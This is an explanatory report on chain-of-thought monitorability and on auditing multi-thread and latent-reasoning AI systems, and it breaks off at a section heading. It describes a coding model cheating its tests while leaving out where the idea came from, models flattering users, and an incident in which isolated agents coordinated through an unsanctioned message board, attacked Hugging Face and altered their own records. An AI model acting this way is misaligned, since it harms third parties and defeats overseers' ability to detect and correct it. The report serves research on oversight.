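A chain of thought can be incomplete and still give an overseer what they need. For example, a coding model that has to make a program pass its tests might write that the tests cover only three inputs and that it will return the expected values for those three. It got the idea from a comment in one of the files but leaves that out. The omission makes the chain of thought unfaithful, but anyone who reads it will catch the cheating. A chain of thought can also be accurate but too compressed for a monitor to follow.

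AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. Monitorability is easier to test than faithfulness, because researchers would need to know everything that produced an answer to establish that a chain of thought is fully faithful. To test monitorability, they choose one property they can check independently, such as whether the model used a hint, and see whether a monitor can detect it. The result depends on the monitor as well as the model, so a low score may mean that the text is uninformative or that a better monitor would have found more in it.

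The largest set of such tests comes from OpenAI, whose researchers published 13 evaluations covering 24 task environments in December 2025, in a paper called *Monitoring Monitorability*. The evaluations work in three ways:

- In an intervention evaluation, the testers change something in the model's situation, as in the hint test, and the monitor has to find evidence of the change in the reasoning.
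- In a process evaluation, the task has only a few possible solutions, such as a proof that requires one of certain theorems. Human experts list the solutions, and the monitor has to work out which steps the model took.
- In an outcome-property evaluation, the testers can measure something about the result, such as whether a program cheats its tests, and the monitor has to predict it from the reasoning or the actions.

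OpenAI found most leading reasoning models fairly monitorable. In almost every setting, monitors that read the chain of thought did substantially better than monitors that saw only the model's actions and final answers. Monitors also benefited more from extra thinking time when they could read the chain of thought. The clearest exception was Scruples, a test of whether a monitor can tell that a model is adjusting its answer to please the user. Monitorability was very low on this test, as one would expect if agreeing with someone takes little thought.

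Monitoring the written reasoning has an advantage over watching actions, but an overseer may come to depend on the text when the actions look normal. Brodsky (2026), in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*, reported research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong.

OpenAI also found that asking the model a follow-up question after it has answered improves detection with little extra work. The tester leaves the original question, reasoning and answer in place and asks, for instance, whether the hint made a real difference or whether the model did anything questionable. The model reasons again before it replies, and the monitor reads that new reasoning as well. Detection improved most when the model had reasoned only briefly the first time, and repeating the follow-up question improved it further.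 The benefit was smaller when the monitor saw only the model's reply and not the reasoning behind it. Business customers of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google normally see only the reply too, so they should expect less from questioning a model about its own conduct than the developer would get.

### Scoring a monitor

Suppose testers run the hint test on 200 questions and the hint changes 60 of the answers. A monitor reads all 200 chains of thought and flags those in which the hint appears to have affected the answer.

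| | Monitor flags | Monitor does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hint changed the answer | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| Hint did not change the answer | 7 | 133 | 140 |

Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the monitor catches, and specificity is the share of harmless cases that it leaves alone. OpenAI's main score, called g-mean², multiplies them:

- sensitivity = 45 / 60 = 0.75
- specificity = 133 / 140 = 0.95
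- g-mean² = 0.75 × 0.95 ≈ 0.71

Multiplying sensitivity by specificity accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. A monitor that flagged all 200 cases would have a sensitivity of 1 but a specificity of zero, and one that flagged none would have the reverse, so the product would be zero for both. A monitor that flags a random share p of the cases, without reading them, scores p × (1 − p), which is never more than 0.25, so 0.25 is a better baseline than zero for judging a reported score.

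The product doesn't show which kind of error the monitor makes more often. If sensitivity were 0.95 and specificity 0.75, instead of the reverse, the score would still be 0.71, but the monitor would miss 3 real cases instead of 15 and raise 35 false alarms instead of 7. A hospital and an online shop might reasonably prefer different monitors even when the scores are the same.

None of these numbers reflects how common the behaviour is. In the test, 45 of the 52 flags were real cases, so a flag was right 87% of the time. If the same monitor examined 100,000 decisions, 100 of them affected by improper influence, it would catch 75 of those and also flag 5% of the other 99,900, which is 4,995 false alarms. Only about one flag in 68 would be correct, even though sensitivity and specificity had not changed. Anyone planning to use a monitor therefore needs to estimate how often the problem occurs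 and how many flags the reviewers can handle.

The figure of 60 changed answers is also uncertain, because models often answer differently when asked the same question twice. Suppose the testers repeat the 200 questions without any hint, and 12 answers move to the option the hint would have suggested. Then about 12 of the 60 changes would have happened anyway, and in those cases the chain of thought had no influence from the hint to report. If all 12 are among the 15 that the monitor missed, it really caught 45 out of 48, or 94%. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released most of OpenAI's test data and a correction that makes the estimates more robust on questions where this noise dominates. The correction relies on cross-fitting, which typically uses one part of the data to choose which questions to keep and another to calculate the score.

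OpenAI acknowledges other limits. Each evaluation covers a single property, and many properties remain untested. Models may recognise that they are being tested. As models behave better in tests, testers have fewer bad cases from which to estimate a monitor's sensitivity. They can use harmless properties instead, such as which theorem a model used, but nobody knows how well a monitor's success at detecting theorems predicts its success at detecting deception.

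### The effects of size and training

To study how a model's size affects how easily it can be monitored, OpenAI trained a family of models, some with up to 100 times as much computing power as others in pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. It then gave all of them the same reinforcement learning on mathematics, science and coding. Among models with equal scores on standard tests, a smaller model that reasoned at length was easier to monitor than a larger one that reasoned briefly.

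A developer can therefore gain some monitorability by running a smaller model for longer. This takes more computation and slightly lowers ability, a tradeoff OpenAI calls a monitorability tax. The finding is somewhat uncertain because OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one did not fit the trend. The comparison also does not account for how long a user would have to wait for the answer.

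In OpenAI's two large training runs, reinforcement learning made the models more monitorable in its early steps and did little harm to monitorability overall. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) studied such early gains in two much smaller models, with about 1.5 billion and 4 billion parameters, trained on problems whose answers a program can check. The gains depended on the mix of training problems. They also tended to appear together across mathematics, code, science and instruction-following, which suggests that monitorability depends on something these fields share. If that holds for larger models, an auditor could test one field and learn something about the others.

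### Whether models can shape their reasoning on request

A model that omits a hint because mentioning it served no purpose is a smaller problem than one that can deliberately keep things out of its text. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, published in March 2026, measured this ability, which the company calls controllability. Its test suite, CoT-Control, contains over 13,000 tasks. Each combines a problem from an existing benchmark with an instruction about the reasoning, such as to write only in lowercase or to avoid a certain word. The score is the share of chains of thought that follow the instruction.

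All 13 models did badly, and the leading ones scored between 0.1% and 15.4%. The accompanying paper, *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought*, gives the example of a genetics problem that the model must think through without using the word "chromosome". Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed instructions of this type 5% of the time. Models often wrote that they were breaking the instruction and then went on breaking it, so the failures did not come from misunderstanding. Telling a model that someone was monitoring its reasoning raised compliance only slightly.

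Larger models had somewhat more control over their chains of thought, and models that reasoned for longer had less. Reinforcement learning also reduced control. One small open model, OLMo-3-7B, lost more than nine tenths of its control during training on mathematics. *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought*, a post by Chen, McCarthy and colleagues about the same work, offers two guesses about why recent Claude models had less control than earlier ones. One is that the recent models had more reinforcement learning. The other is that Anthropic might have put direct training pressure on the reasoning of earlier models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

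Following an instruction about lowercase letters is quite different from hiding a motive. OpenAI calls the tasks a practical proxy, because the ideal test would need a model that had harmful aims of its own and tried to conceal them. The company also says that nobody yet understands why control is so low. It recommends using the score as an early warning. Low scores in March 2026 did not guarantee that scores would stay low, and Astra later had greater control.

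The test gives early warning only if someone runs it in time. Cheng reported in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (October 2026) that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had more control than any other current model at the time, and that nobody had noticed because the test did not exist when Google released the model. Cheng also found that even Google's weaker models had more control than OpenAI's. If so, general ability alone does not determine how much control a model has, and the developer's training choices probably matter.

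### Why OpenAI expects monitoring to get harder

In November 2026 OpenAI published a broader study of how a model's development affects monitorability. The study measured monitorability indirectly, through two abilities that could each make monitoring fail. A model that can solve problems without a chain of thought has less need to write its reasoning down, and a model that can control its chain of thought may be able to write something other than its actual reasoning.

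The study's link between predicting text well and reasoning without writing concerns the base model, the product of pretraining. The usual measure of how well a model predicts text is perplexity. If a model assigned probability p₁ to the first token that actually came next, p₂ to the second, and so on for N tokens, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N)

Lower perplexity means better prediction. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely tokens. At one in four, the perplexity is 4. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collected further evidence for the link between lower perplexity and less monitorable reasoning, and argued that all leading developers should publish it for their own models. The finding is uncomfortable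 because pretraining consists of lowering perplexity, so a developer cannot avoid the side effect by dropping some optional technique.

OpenAI also found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over its chain of thought. The March result for reinforcement learning was the opposite. The two findings could both be right if the effect depends on what the training rewards. OLMo-3-7B's reinforcement learning covered only mathematics, where following odd instructions about style earns no reward, while a commercial model's training is more varied. This explanation is untested, so for now an auditor should not assume that more reinforcement learning either increases or decreases control.

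OpenAI concluded that the two measures, though imperfect, together indicate that its models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as it scales them up. AISI's tests of recent models before their release suggest the same. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on Astra's system card, says that OpenAI attributed the model's decline in monitorability to its greater ability, not to its architecture or to direct pressure on its reasoning. The commentary calls this extremely bad news if true, and it does seem worse than a design fault, which a developer could reverse. The commentary adds that newer training data may include many descriptions of AI companies monitoring chains of thought, a possibility it says OpenAI did not consider.

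The decline may not be inevitable, because developers can also train for monitorability. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, proposed an extra training stage that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the answer that follows. They measure this with mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Mutual information is high if a reader who sees only the question is unsure what the model will do, but a reader who also sees the reasoning is nearly certain. The method needs no labelled examples of bad behaviour. It also needs no monitor, so the model can't learn to satisfy one.

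The researchers tried the method on three models whose reasoning they had deliberately made harder to monitor, and monitorability improved in all three. In models with undamaged reasoning, it helped monitors predict unsafe answers. However, in the hint test, a chain of thought that argues for 42 is highly informative about the answer 42, whether or not it mentions the professor. Rewarding information about the answer should therefore help an overseer predict what a model will do, but it may do less to reveal why.

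### Whether the text is an explanation at all

All this work assumes that the words in a chain of thought mean roughly what they appear to mean. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, and colleagues reject that assumption in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025). They argue that a model writes these words because, during training, writing them made a correct answer more likely. Rewarding correct answers doesn't require the steps in between to be correct. The text sounds like a person thinking because the model learned from text that people wrote. They consider this resemblance a hazard because it makes users more confident in the answer than the steps justify.

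Their group backed this up with an experiment in *Beyond Semantics* (2025), in which Stechly, Valmeekam and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch to find paths through mazes. For the intermediate text, they used records of the steps taken by a standard search algorithm. These records follow strict rules, so a program could check every step. A model trained on correct records often found a correct path after writing an invalid record. Another model, trained on mazes paired with records from other mazes, solved mazes about as well as the first and did better on some unfamiliar types. Intermediate text can evidently help a model without describing how the model reached its answer.

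How far this applies to a system like Astra is open to dispute. The maze models never learned English, so they lack the habits of human language that Korbak and colleagues rely on to keep chains of thought readable. Monitoring can also work even if, as Kambhampati argues, the text isn't an explanation. The text only has to vary with the behaviour in a way the monitor can detect, and the monitor in the worked example caught 45 of 60 cases. Marcus (2026), in *Red Alert*, cites Kambhampati on the imperfections of monitoring but still objects to OpenAI making models harder to monitor.

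The sceptics' case is much stronger when someone offers a chain of thought as the reason for a particular decision. A monitor's success rate over many cases does not show that the reason given in one case is true. After the maze experiment, a reader also cannot assume that the steps before a correct answer were valid, or that the model used those steps even if they were.

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu, Potts and colleagues, 2021) sets a stricter standard for explanations by treating them as causal claims that can be tested by intervening on the network. Its simplest example is a network that adds three numbers. If the explanation is that the network first adds two of them and then adds the third, some part of the network should hold the first sum. Replacing that part's contents with the first sum from another problem should change the output by exactly the difference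 between the two sums. An explanation that fails this test is wrong, even if it sounds plausible.

The same idea works on written reasoning. In the divisor problem, a tester can change the remainder from the first division from 147 to 154 and let the model continue. Since 462 is exactly 3 × 154, a model that relies on its text should now answer 154. If it still answers 21, it may have ignored the changed line or corrected the error, and the tester has to read the rest of the text to find out which. Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic made edits like this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). They found that models relied heavily on their written steps for some tasks and hardly at all for others, and that larger models relied on them less on most tasks. A result for arithmetic may therefore not hold for loan decisions, so an auditor has to repeat the test on the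 kind of decision in question. This requires access to the raw reasoning and permission to alter it, which customers don't have when a hosted model returns only summaries.

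## Auditing a system that reasons in many threads at once

The tests so far treat a model's reasoning as one text that leads to one answer. Many systems now work on a problem in several threads at once, inside one model or across a team of agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks). Even if every thread is a readable and accurate record of its reasoning, an auditor has to find out which threads existed, what passed between them and which ones shaped the answer.

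*A Survey on Parallel Reasoning* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2025) describes parallel reasoning in three stages. The system splits a question into several inputs, which may be identical copies, runs the model on all of them at once, and combines the results. The survey's main division is between threads that stay separate until the end and threads that exchange information along the way. An auditor needs a slightly finer division, because each arrangement loses evidence in a different place.

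| Arrangement | How threads affect one another | Evidence that can go missing |
|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts, then a vote or selection | Not at all before the end | The attempts that lose |
| Threads that split and rejoin within one run | Through the text at the join | Whatever a summary or a cut-off leaves out |
| Streams that read one another as the model writes them | Continuously | Which stream influenced which |
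| Teams of agents | Through messages and shared files | Private contexts and messages sent elsewhere |

### Attempts that lose the vote

In the simplest arrangement, a model answers the same question many times and a program returns the most common answer. Suppose a model tries the divisor problem ten times and answers 21 four times, 7 three times and 42 three times, so the program returns 21. An auditor who receives only one of the four chains of thought that reached 21 will see three correct divisions and no sign that the other six attempts were wrong.

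Other systems use a separate scoring model to rank the attempts and return the best. Suppose there are 16 independent attempts, each with a 10% chance of containing a sentence that reveals an improper influence. The chance that at least one contains such a sentence is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81%. If these sentences don't affect the scores, the returned attempt has only a 10% chance of containing one. That chance may be even lower, since a scoring model that gives tidy reasoning higher scores will tend to reject attempts that reveal the influence.

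The survey by Wang and colleagues also covers methods that stop an attempt early when the model's confidence drops. A log of finished attempts would omit those attempts. In other methods it covers, another model writes a new answer from all the candidates. None of the original attempts then contains the full reasoning behind the answer, so the auditor also needs that model's chain of thought.

### Threads that split and rejoin

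Some models decide for themselves when to divide the work. Lian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ThreadWeaver*, trained the open-weight model Qwen3-8B to do this on mathematics problems. A run has three steps, which can repeat:

1. The model reasons in the ordinary way until it writes an outline that lists separate sub-tasks.
2. A controlling program, the orchestrator, sends the model one request for each sub-task. The threads run at the same time and cannot see one another.
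3. The orchestrator places the full text of all the threads one after another, and the model continues from there.

On six mathematics benchmarks, the model averaged 71.9%, against 72.2% for the ordinary reasoning version of Qwen3-8B, and it answered up to 1.53 times as fast. The design is also convenient to audit. The orchestrator issues every request, so it already has the exact text each thread received and returned, and only needs to save it.

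The join is less transparent in *Parallel-R1* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). The model also opens parallel paths at a difficult step, but it then writes a summary that settles any conflicts between them before the main reasoning resumes. The paths stay in the model's context, so the system can keep them. But an auditor who receives only the main reasoning and the summaries will not see that, for example, two of three paths disagreed with the conclusion.

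Zheng and colleagues also found that the model used the paths to search for a solution early in training, and later mostly to check an answer from several angles. Both kinds of path look the same in a log, but those that search for a solution are better evidence of how the model reached its answer. A path that checks an existing answer may only justify it.

A time limit can also remove evidence. In *Second Thought* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026), four side branches start each time an agent finishes thinking and begins to act, and they run while it waits for its tools. One checks the agent's assumptions, one recalls earlier constraints, one rehearses the next steps and one drafts alternatives. When the tool's result arrives, the system stops all four, deletes any unfinished thought and keeps at most five thoughts from each branch.

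A deleted thought might have identified a false assumption. The method also produces many side branches, about 211 per task when DeepSeek-V4-Flash used it on a set of software-repair tasks and averaged 52.8 turns. The surviving thoughts go at the end of the message that contains the tool's result, so a reader could mistake the model's speculation for something the tool reported unless the log labels the thoughts.

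### Streams that read one another

In the arrangements above, threads influence one another only at a join. Su, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stream LLMs*, removed that restriction. Their model writes several streams of text side by side, like the columns of a table. Each forward pass fills in one row, with one token or a blank in each column. With H streams, the probability of the whole table is

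p(y⁽¹⁾, …, y⁽ᴴ⁾) = ∏ₕ ∏ₜ p(yₜ⁽ʰ⁾ | all tokens before row t in all H streams)

Here yₜ⁽ʰ⁾ is the token in row t of stream h. If one stream writes the remainder 147 in row 40, every other stream can use it from row 41. The faster version of the training code also lets a token depend on some other tokens in its own row, which Su and colleagues consider harmless.

The design is meant to make a model faster, since it can think while it is still reading the question, and also easier to oversee. Su and colleagues suggest that extra streams let a model write down considerations that would not appear in its answer or in reasoning devoted to solving the problem. To test this, they trained Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, to use ten streams. One carries the user's input, one carries the answer, and the other eight are internal, each with a role such as analysis, scepticism,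 curiosity or synthesis.

The training data consisted of 3,864 synthetic conversations written by Anthropic's Claude Opus models, with an average length of about 100 rows. The researchers trained a smaller model, based on Qwen3-8B, in the same way. They then compared both with the original models on four measures, using another language model as the judge:

- *Awareness of monitoring* is how often the reasoning discusses the possibility that someone is watching, when the prompt contains clear cues that someone is.
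- *Unspoken awareness* is how often this discussion appears in the reasoning but not in the answer.
- *Monitor accuracy* is how often a monitor that reads the reasoning assigns the behaviour to the right one of six categories, such as deceptive compliance or self-preservation.
- *Unspoken concern* is how often the reasoning raises a relevant worry that the answer omits. For a question about extreme dieting, one such worry would be the risk to the heart.

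| Measure | Qwen3-8B | With streams | Qwen3.5-27B | With streams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of monitoring | 0.37 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Unspoken awareness | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Monitor accuracy | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.44 |
| Unspoken concern | 0.07 | 0.42 | 0.06 | 0.44 |

Su and colleagues describe the stream models as substantially more monitorable on all four measures, but for the larger model unspoken awareness fell slightly. Each test also had only about 50 items. For the larger model, only unspoken concern rose by more than chance could easily explain, with 95% intervals of 0.00 to 0.14 before and 0.30 to 0.58 after.

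Monitor accuracy is less impressive than the researchers' comparison with random guessing suggests. Guessing randomly among the six categories would score 17%, but 23 of the 50 test cases were examples of deceptive compliance, so a monitor that always gave that label would have scored 46%, slightly more than the 44% for the larger stream model. The monitor was not given these proportions, so its score still reflects some information from the text, but it would not be good enough to rely on.

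The unspoken concern score rises when the model writes down more of its worries internally, which helps a monitor, but also when it stops mentioning them in its answer, which harms the user. An overseer would want to measure these separately. The test conditions may also have affected the scores, because the stream models could write at most 512 rows, which limited their answers to 512 tokens, while the original models had 4,096 tokens for reasoning and answer together.

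### Whether the streams explain the answer

Even if the scores were high and the samples large, the streams would be informative to a reader but might still play no part in producing the answer. Su and colleagues write that the streams "are not decorative" because a reader can use them to classify behaviour and recover omitted concerns, but this is only evidence of correlation. A model trained to fill a column headed "scepticism" will write sceptical remarks there whether or not the answer depends on them.

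Another of their experiments suggests caution about such labels. They gave two small models a separate stream to audit each solution as they wrote it. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, accuracy was about one to two points higher than when the models reflected after solving. But the researchers attribute the gains largely to corrected formatting, not to substantive reflection.

Finding out what a stream contributes requires an intervention, as it does for a single chain of thought. Su and colleagues define a quantity for one version of their training that an auditor could adapt:

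shift = ln p(token | all streams) − ln p(token | its own stream only)

The change in a token's log probability when the other streams are hidden can be used to give extra weight to tokens that depend on those streams. An auditor could instead hide one internal stream at a time. If the model gives the answer 21 a probability of 0.9 with the checking stream and 0.3 without it, hiding that stream lowers the log probability by ln 3, or about 1.1. If the probability stays at 0.9, the checking stream had no direct effect on that token.

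A zero is hard to interpret for two reasons. The hidden stream may already have influenced the others in earlier rows, so the auditor also has to run the model again from the beginning without it. And if two streams contain the same point, hiding only one of them changes nothing, even if the answer depends on that point, so the auditor should also hide streams in groups. Su and colleagues report no such test on their ten-stream models, so nobody yet knows how much of the eight internal columns the answers depended on.

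### Messages that people cannot read

Threads can also influence one another without exchanging text. In *LACE* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), several threads attempt the same problem, and extra attention layers let each thread draw on the others' activations. A learned gate controls how much gets through. Accuracy improved by more than seven points over standard parallel search. Each thread still writes out its reasoning, but when one thread changes course because of another, the log contains no message that explains why.

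At the end, each thread in this system also labels its own attempt, and training rewards the model for marking exactly one as the best. The model's choice therefore depends partly on comparisons made in its activations. An auditor can record which thread the model chose, but the text alone may not show why.

Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest unreadable chain of computation. Adding threads that communicate in text increases the amount of parallel computation but not the opaque serial depth, because the count restarts at each written token.

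If the agents exchanged internal states instead, the path would continue from one agent into the next, and each handover would add the depth of a full pass, as each step of latent reasoning does within a single model. The same applies if a system adds together the numbers that represent several threads' words, since Sheffield and colleagues do not count the sum as readable. Shared storage is worse if people cannot read it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat the depth as unlimited when a model can read from a persistent memory of this kind, because any amount of earlier computation might have produced the contents.

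An auditor needs a record of which threads had access to which others, even when depth is low. In *LACE*, information still moves only upwards through the layers until each thread writes its next token, so the extra layers should add only modestly to depth. But the influence between threads is still invisible, and depth does not measure it.

### How many threads to read

Once the threads are on record, somebody has to read them, and there may be far too many. Suppose a system ran 1,000 threads, 5 of which contain something that matters, and an auditor reads 100 at random. The auditor misses all five only if every one of them is among the 900 unread threads:

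P(at least one found) = 1 − (900 × 899 × 898 × 897 × 896) / (1,000 × 999 × 998 × 997 × 996) ≈ 0.41

An auditor who reads a tenth of the threads therefore has a 41% chance of finding any that matter. A 95% chance requires reading 450 threads, or 950 if only one thread matters.

These figures assume that the auditor always recognises an important thread. If the monitor catches only three quarters of them, as in the previous section's worked example, the chance of finding at least one in a sample of 100 falls to about 32%. Finding all the important threads is much harder than finding one. A sample of 450 has less than a 2% chance of containing all five, and the auditor would need to sample 990 of the 1,000 threads to raise that chance to 95%.

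Auditing threads one at a time has a serious weakness when a problem arises only from their combination. Suppose a bank's system divides the work of setting interest rates. One thread tidies the data by replacing each applicant's address with a district code. Another finds that customers with some codes default more often. A third recommends higher rates for those codes, without mentioning what the codes stand for. An auditor who reads the threads separately could pass every one as routine analysis, even though together they lead the bank to charge people more because of where they live.

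In the extreme case, an auditor who reads only one thread can do no better than guess the system's decision. For example, two threads might each produce a random digit, and the decision might depend on the last digit of their sum. If the auditor sees a 7 in one thread, all ten possible last digits are still equally likely until they see the digit in the other thread.

Comparing every pair of threads is rarely practical. A thousand threads make 499,500 pairs and more than 166 million groups of three. With a record of what each thread read, the auditor has far less to check. If each thread read three others, there are only 3,000 connections, and the auditor can start at the decision and work backwards through the threads that fed into it. In the bank's case, the auditor would trace the recommended rates to the table of codes, and the table to the addresses.

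### An audit after the fact

An incident in July 2026 showed how hard such an audit becomes when nobody has planned for it. During an OpenAI test of hacking skills, agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to communicate on an unsanctioned message board and used it to coordinate an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let outside investigators examine what had happened, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is their account.

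Three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and interviewed nine of its researchers. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents had joined the attack. The investigators worked from about 1,300 transcripts that included the raw chains of thought. Many were millions of tokens long. Even if each were only one million tokens long, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 50 hours to read one transcript and about 65,000 hours to read them all.

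The investigators therefore had AI agents do most of the reading, using about $400,000 in computing credits from OpenAI. These analysts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also run around 5% of the agents in the incident. They produced well over a thousand pages, made errors that took time to notice, and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. METR found no case of deliberate deception by the analysts but could not rule it out.

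Access to the right transcripts made the largest difference. OpenAI first supplied about 285, which it had found mainly by searching for signs of the intrusion, but these held only about 30% of the relevant activity. For the third visit, OpenAI searched instead for any agent that had been in contact with the message board. This search produced 1,196 transcripts, some of which were already in the first set, but most of which the earlier search had missed. The investigators could then trace messages to the agents that wrote and read them, and work out how the large joint projects had developed.

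The connections revealed structure that no single transcript could have shown. One agent had acted as a coordinator, and nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work from it, directly or through other agents.

To check whether the larger set was complete, METR picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the agent that wrote each one. It found the exact action that produced the message in 93 cases and a likely or certain author in six more. A random sample suited this check because the aim was to estimate a proportion, not to find a rare item. METR concluded that its transcripts covered the agents responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board. The check would miss agents that only read messages or that communicated elsewhere.

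Several gaps remained:

- Some transcripts ended early, and others had lost short periods when the system reset an agent's environment. As a result, the data held only a little over 90% of the activity on the board.
- Individual actions had no recorded times. The investigators estimated them, usually to within a minute, but where there was little to go on an estimate could be hours out.
- The agents had altered some of the records themselves.
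- The investigators could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI had withdrawn even from its own researchers. They could read its reasoning but could not change part of it and see whether the behaviour changed.
- OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions and a range of dates. Related events before and after were out of scope, and OpenAI could remove confidential details from the published account.

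The access was still unusually good. Few outside auditors see any raw chains of thought, and METR credited OpenAI with sharing more data when asked. Most of the remaining difficulties came from records that did not exist or that the investigators had to reconstruct. The messages were also hard to understand. They were ordinary text and would probably count as readable in a calculation of depth, but many were strings of abbreviations and invented names that made little sense out of context.

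### A minimum audit record

An organisation that runs a system with many threads can avoid much of this reconstruction by recording five things as the system works:

1. **Every thread.** Save the full text with the time of each action and the version of the model, including threads that lost a vote, stopped early or crashed.
2. **Its parent.** Record which thread, program or person started it, and with what instructions.
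3. **What it read.** List the messages, files and other threads that it received. If it had access to another thread's activations, say so, because no text will show it.
4. **What the system kept.** Note whether the thread's work went forward in full, as a summary or not at all.
5. **Who chose.** Name the vote, scoring model, time limit, thread or person that decided what to keep.

The operator should keep the record in storage that the agents cannot change, and compare the number of threads in it with the number of requests the orchestrator issued. A difference means that some threads are missing. Where an orchestrator starts every thread, as in the design by Lian and colleagues, nearly all of this information already passes through one program. In a model with continuous streams, the third item is easy to fill in but not very useful, because every stream has access to everything. To find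 out which streams mattered, the auditor has to hide some of them and rerun the model.

For a single loan application, the record might look like this:

| Thread | Parent | What it read | What the system kept | Who chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Decision | The bank's program | Application, lending rules, results of 2 and 3 | Final answer | Thread 1 |
| 2. Income check | Thread 1 | Application | Full text | The orchestrator, by a fixed rule |
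| 3. Address history | Thread 1 | Application, table of districts | One-line summary | Thread 1 |
| 4. Second opinion | Thread 1 | Application, thread 2 | Nothing | A scoring model |

An auditor with time to read only two of these threads in full could reasonably start with the address history, because it used a table of districts and only one line of its reasoning fed into the decision. The auditor could then read the second opinion, because a scoring model rejected it and the applicant might want to know what it recommended.

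## Reading reasoning that is held in numbers rather than words

An audit record can show that one thread used another thread's activations, but not what those activations meant. An auditor has the same problem with a single model that reasons in its activations, because the model produces only long lists of numbers between the question and the answer. Researchers have developed several tools for reading these numbers, but they disagree about what the numbers hold, which partly determines how useful the tools are. Some think a single latent state can carry several lines of thought at once, most of which a one-sentence translation would lose. Others have found models that barely use their latent states, so even a perfect translation would explain little about the answer.

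### How a model can reason without choosing words

An ordinary model turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before the first layer. The last layer produces another list, called the final hidden state. The model uses this list to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, chooses a token, and starts the next pass with that token's embedding.

In COCONUT, Meta's latent-reasoning design, a marker opens a latent phase in which the model uses its final hidden state directly as the next input embedding, instead of choosing a token. It does this for several steps, until a closing marker returns it to ordinary text and it writes the answer. Models need to be trained to work this way, starting with written solutions and replacing the written steps with latent ones in stages.

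Soft Thinking, which Zhang and colleagues published in 2025, needs no training. The model computes its token probabilities as usual but feeds back a weighted average of the embeddings:

next input = p₁e₁ + p₂e₂ + … + p_V e_V

Here p₁ is the probability of the first token in the vocabulary, e₁ is its embedding, and V is the size of the vocabulary. Suppose a model working on the divisor problem gives the token "147" a probability of 0.6 and "21" a probability of 0.4. The next input is then 0.6 times the embedding of "147" plus 0.4 times the embedding of "21". This is meant to let the model continue reasoning with both instead of committing to one. Researchers call a state that represents several candidates this way a superposition.

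### A search that follows every branch

*Reasoning by Superposition* (Zhu, Hao and colleagues, 2025) works out what a latent state could hold in the best case. In the search problem it studies, the model receives a list of one-way links between points, a starting point and two possible destinations, and has to say which destination the links lead to from the start. Suppose the links are A→B, A→C, B→D, C→E and G→F, the start is A, and the destinations are E and F. A model that writes its steps has to choose between B and C. If it picks B, it reaches a dead end at D and has to go back and try C.

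The latent version follows both branches. Each point has its own vector, at right angles to all the others, and the latent state is the sum of the vectors for every point reached so far, scaled to a length of one:

state after c steps = (1/√|V_c|) × Σ u_v, summed over every point v in V_c

V_c is the set of points within c steps of the start, |V_c| is the number of points in it, and u_v is the vector for point v. In the example:

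- at the start, the state is A;
- after one step, it is (A + B + C) / √3;
- after two steps, it is (A + B + C + D + E) / √5.

The model answers by comparing each destination's weight in the state. E has a weight of 1/√5, or about 0.45, and F has a weight of zero, so the answer is E.

Zhu and colleagues proved that a transformer with only two layers can do this. The first layer copies the two ends of each link to one position. In the second layer, the current state attends to the links that start from points it already contains, and adds the points they lead to. A final operation removes faint traces of other points and evens out the weights. The method needs at most as many steps as the diameter of the graph, which is the greatest distance between any two connected points. For a transformer of fixed depth that writes out its steps, the best known method needs a number of steps that grows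 with the square of the number of points. Nobody has proved that a faster written method is impossible, so the latent advantage could be smaller.

The researchers also trained a two-layer model from scratch on problems that took three or four steps, because the proof shows only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them. The model solved nearly all of the problems. Models of the same size that wrote their steps, or answered immediately, solved about 75%, and a 12-layer model that wrote its steps solved 83%. Guessing would have given 50%.

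The model's attention fitted the theory, though the model shifted from following many branches to concentrating on one. At the first latent step, links from points the model had reached received an average attention score of 2.12, compared with 0.04 for other links. By the fourth step, the average for links from reached points had fallen to 0.29, but links on the correct route scored 2.23.

In a follow-up, *Emergence of Superposition*, Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation of why training produces this behaviour when each training example shows only one route. In a simplified model, they tracked how strongly the latent state favours links that start from points it contains. If this preference is too weak, the model treats all links alike, and if it is too strong, the model commits early to points that many links happen to lead to. Training with latent steps raised the preference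 and then held it at a moderate level, which leaves several routes with comparable weight.

### Whether pretrained models do the same

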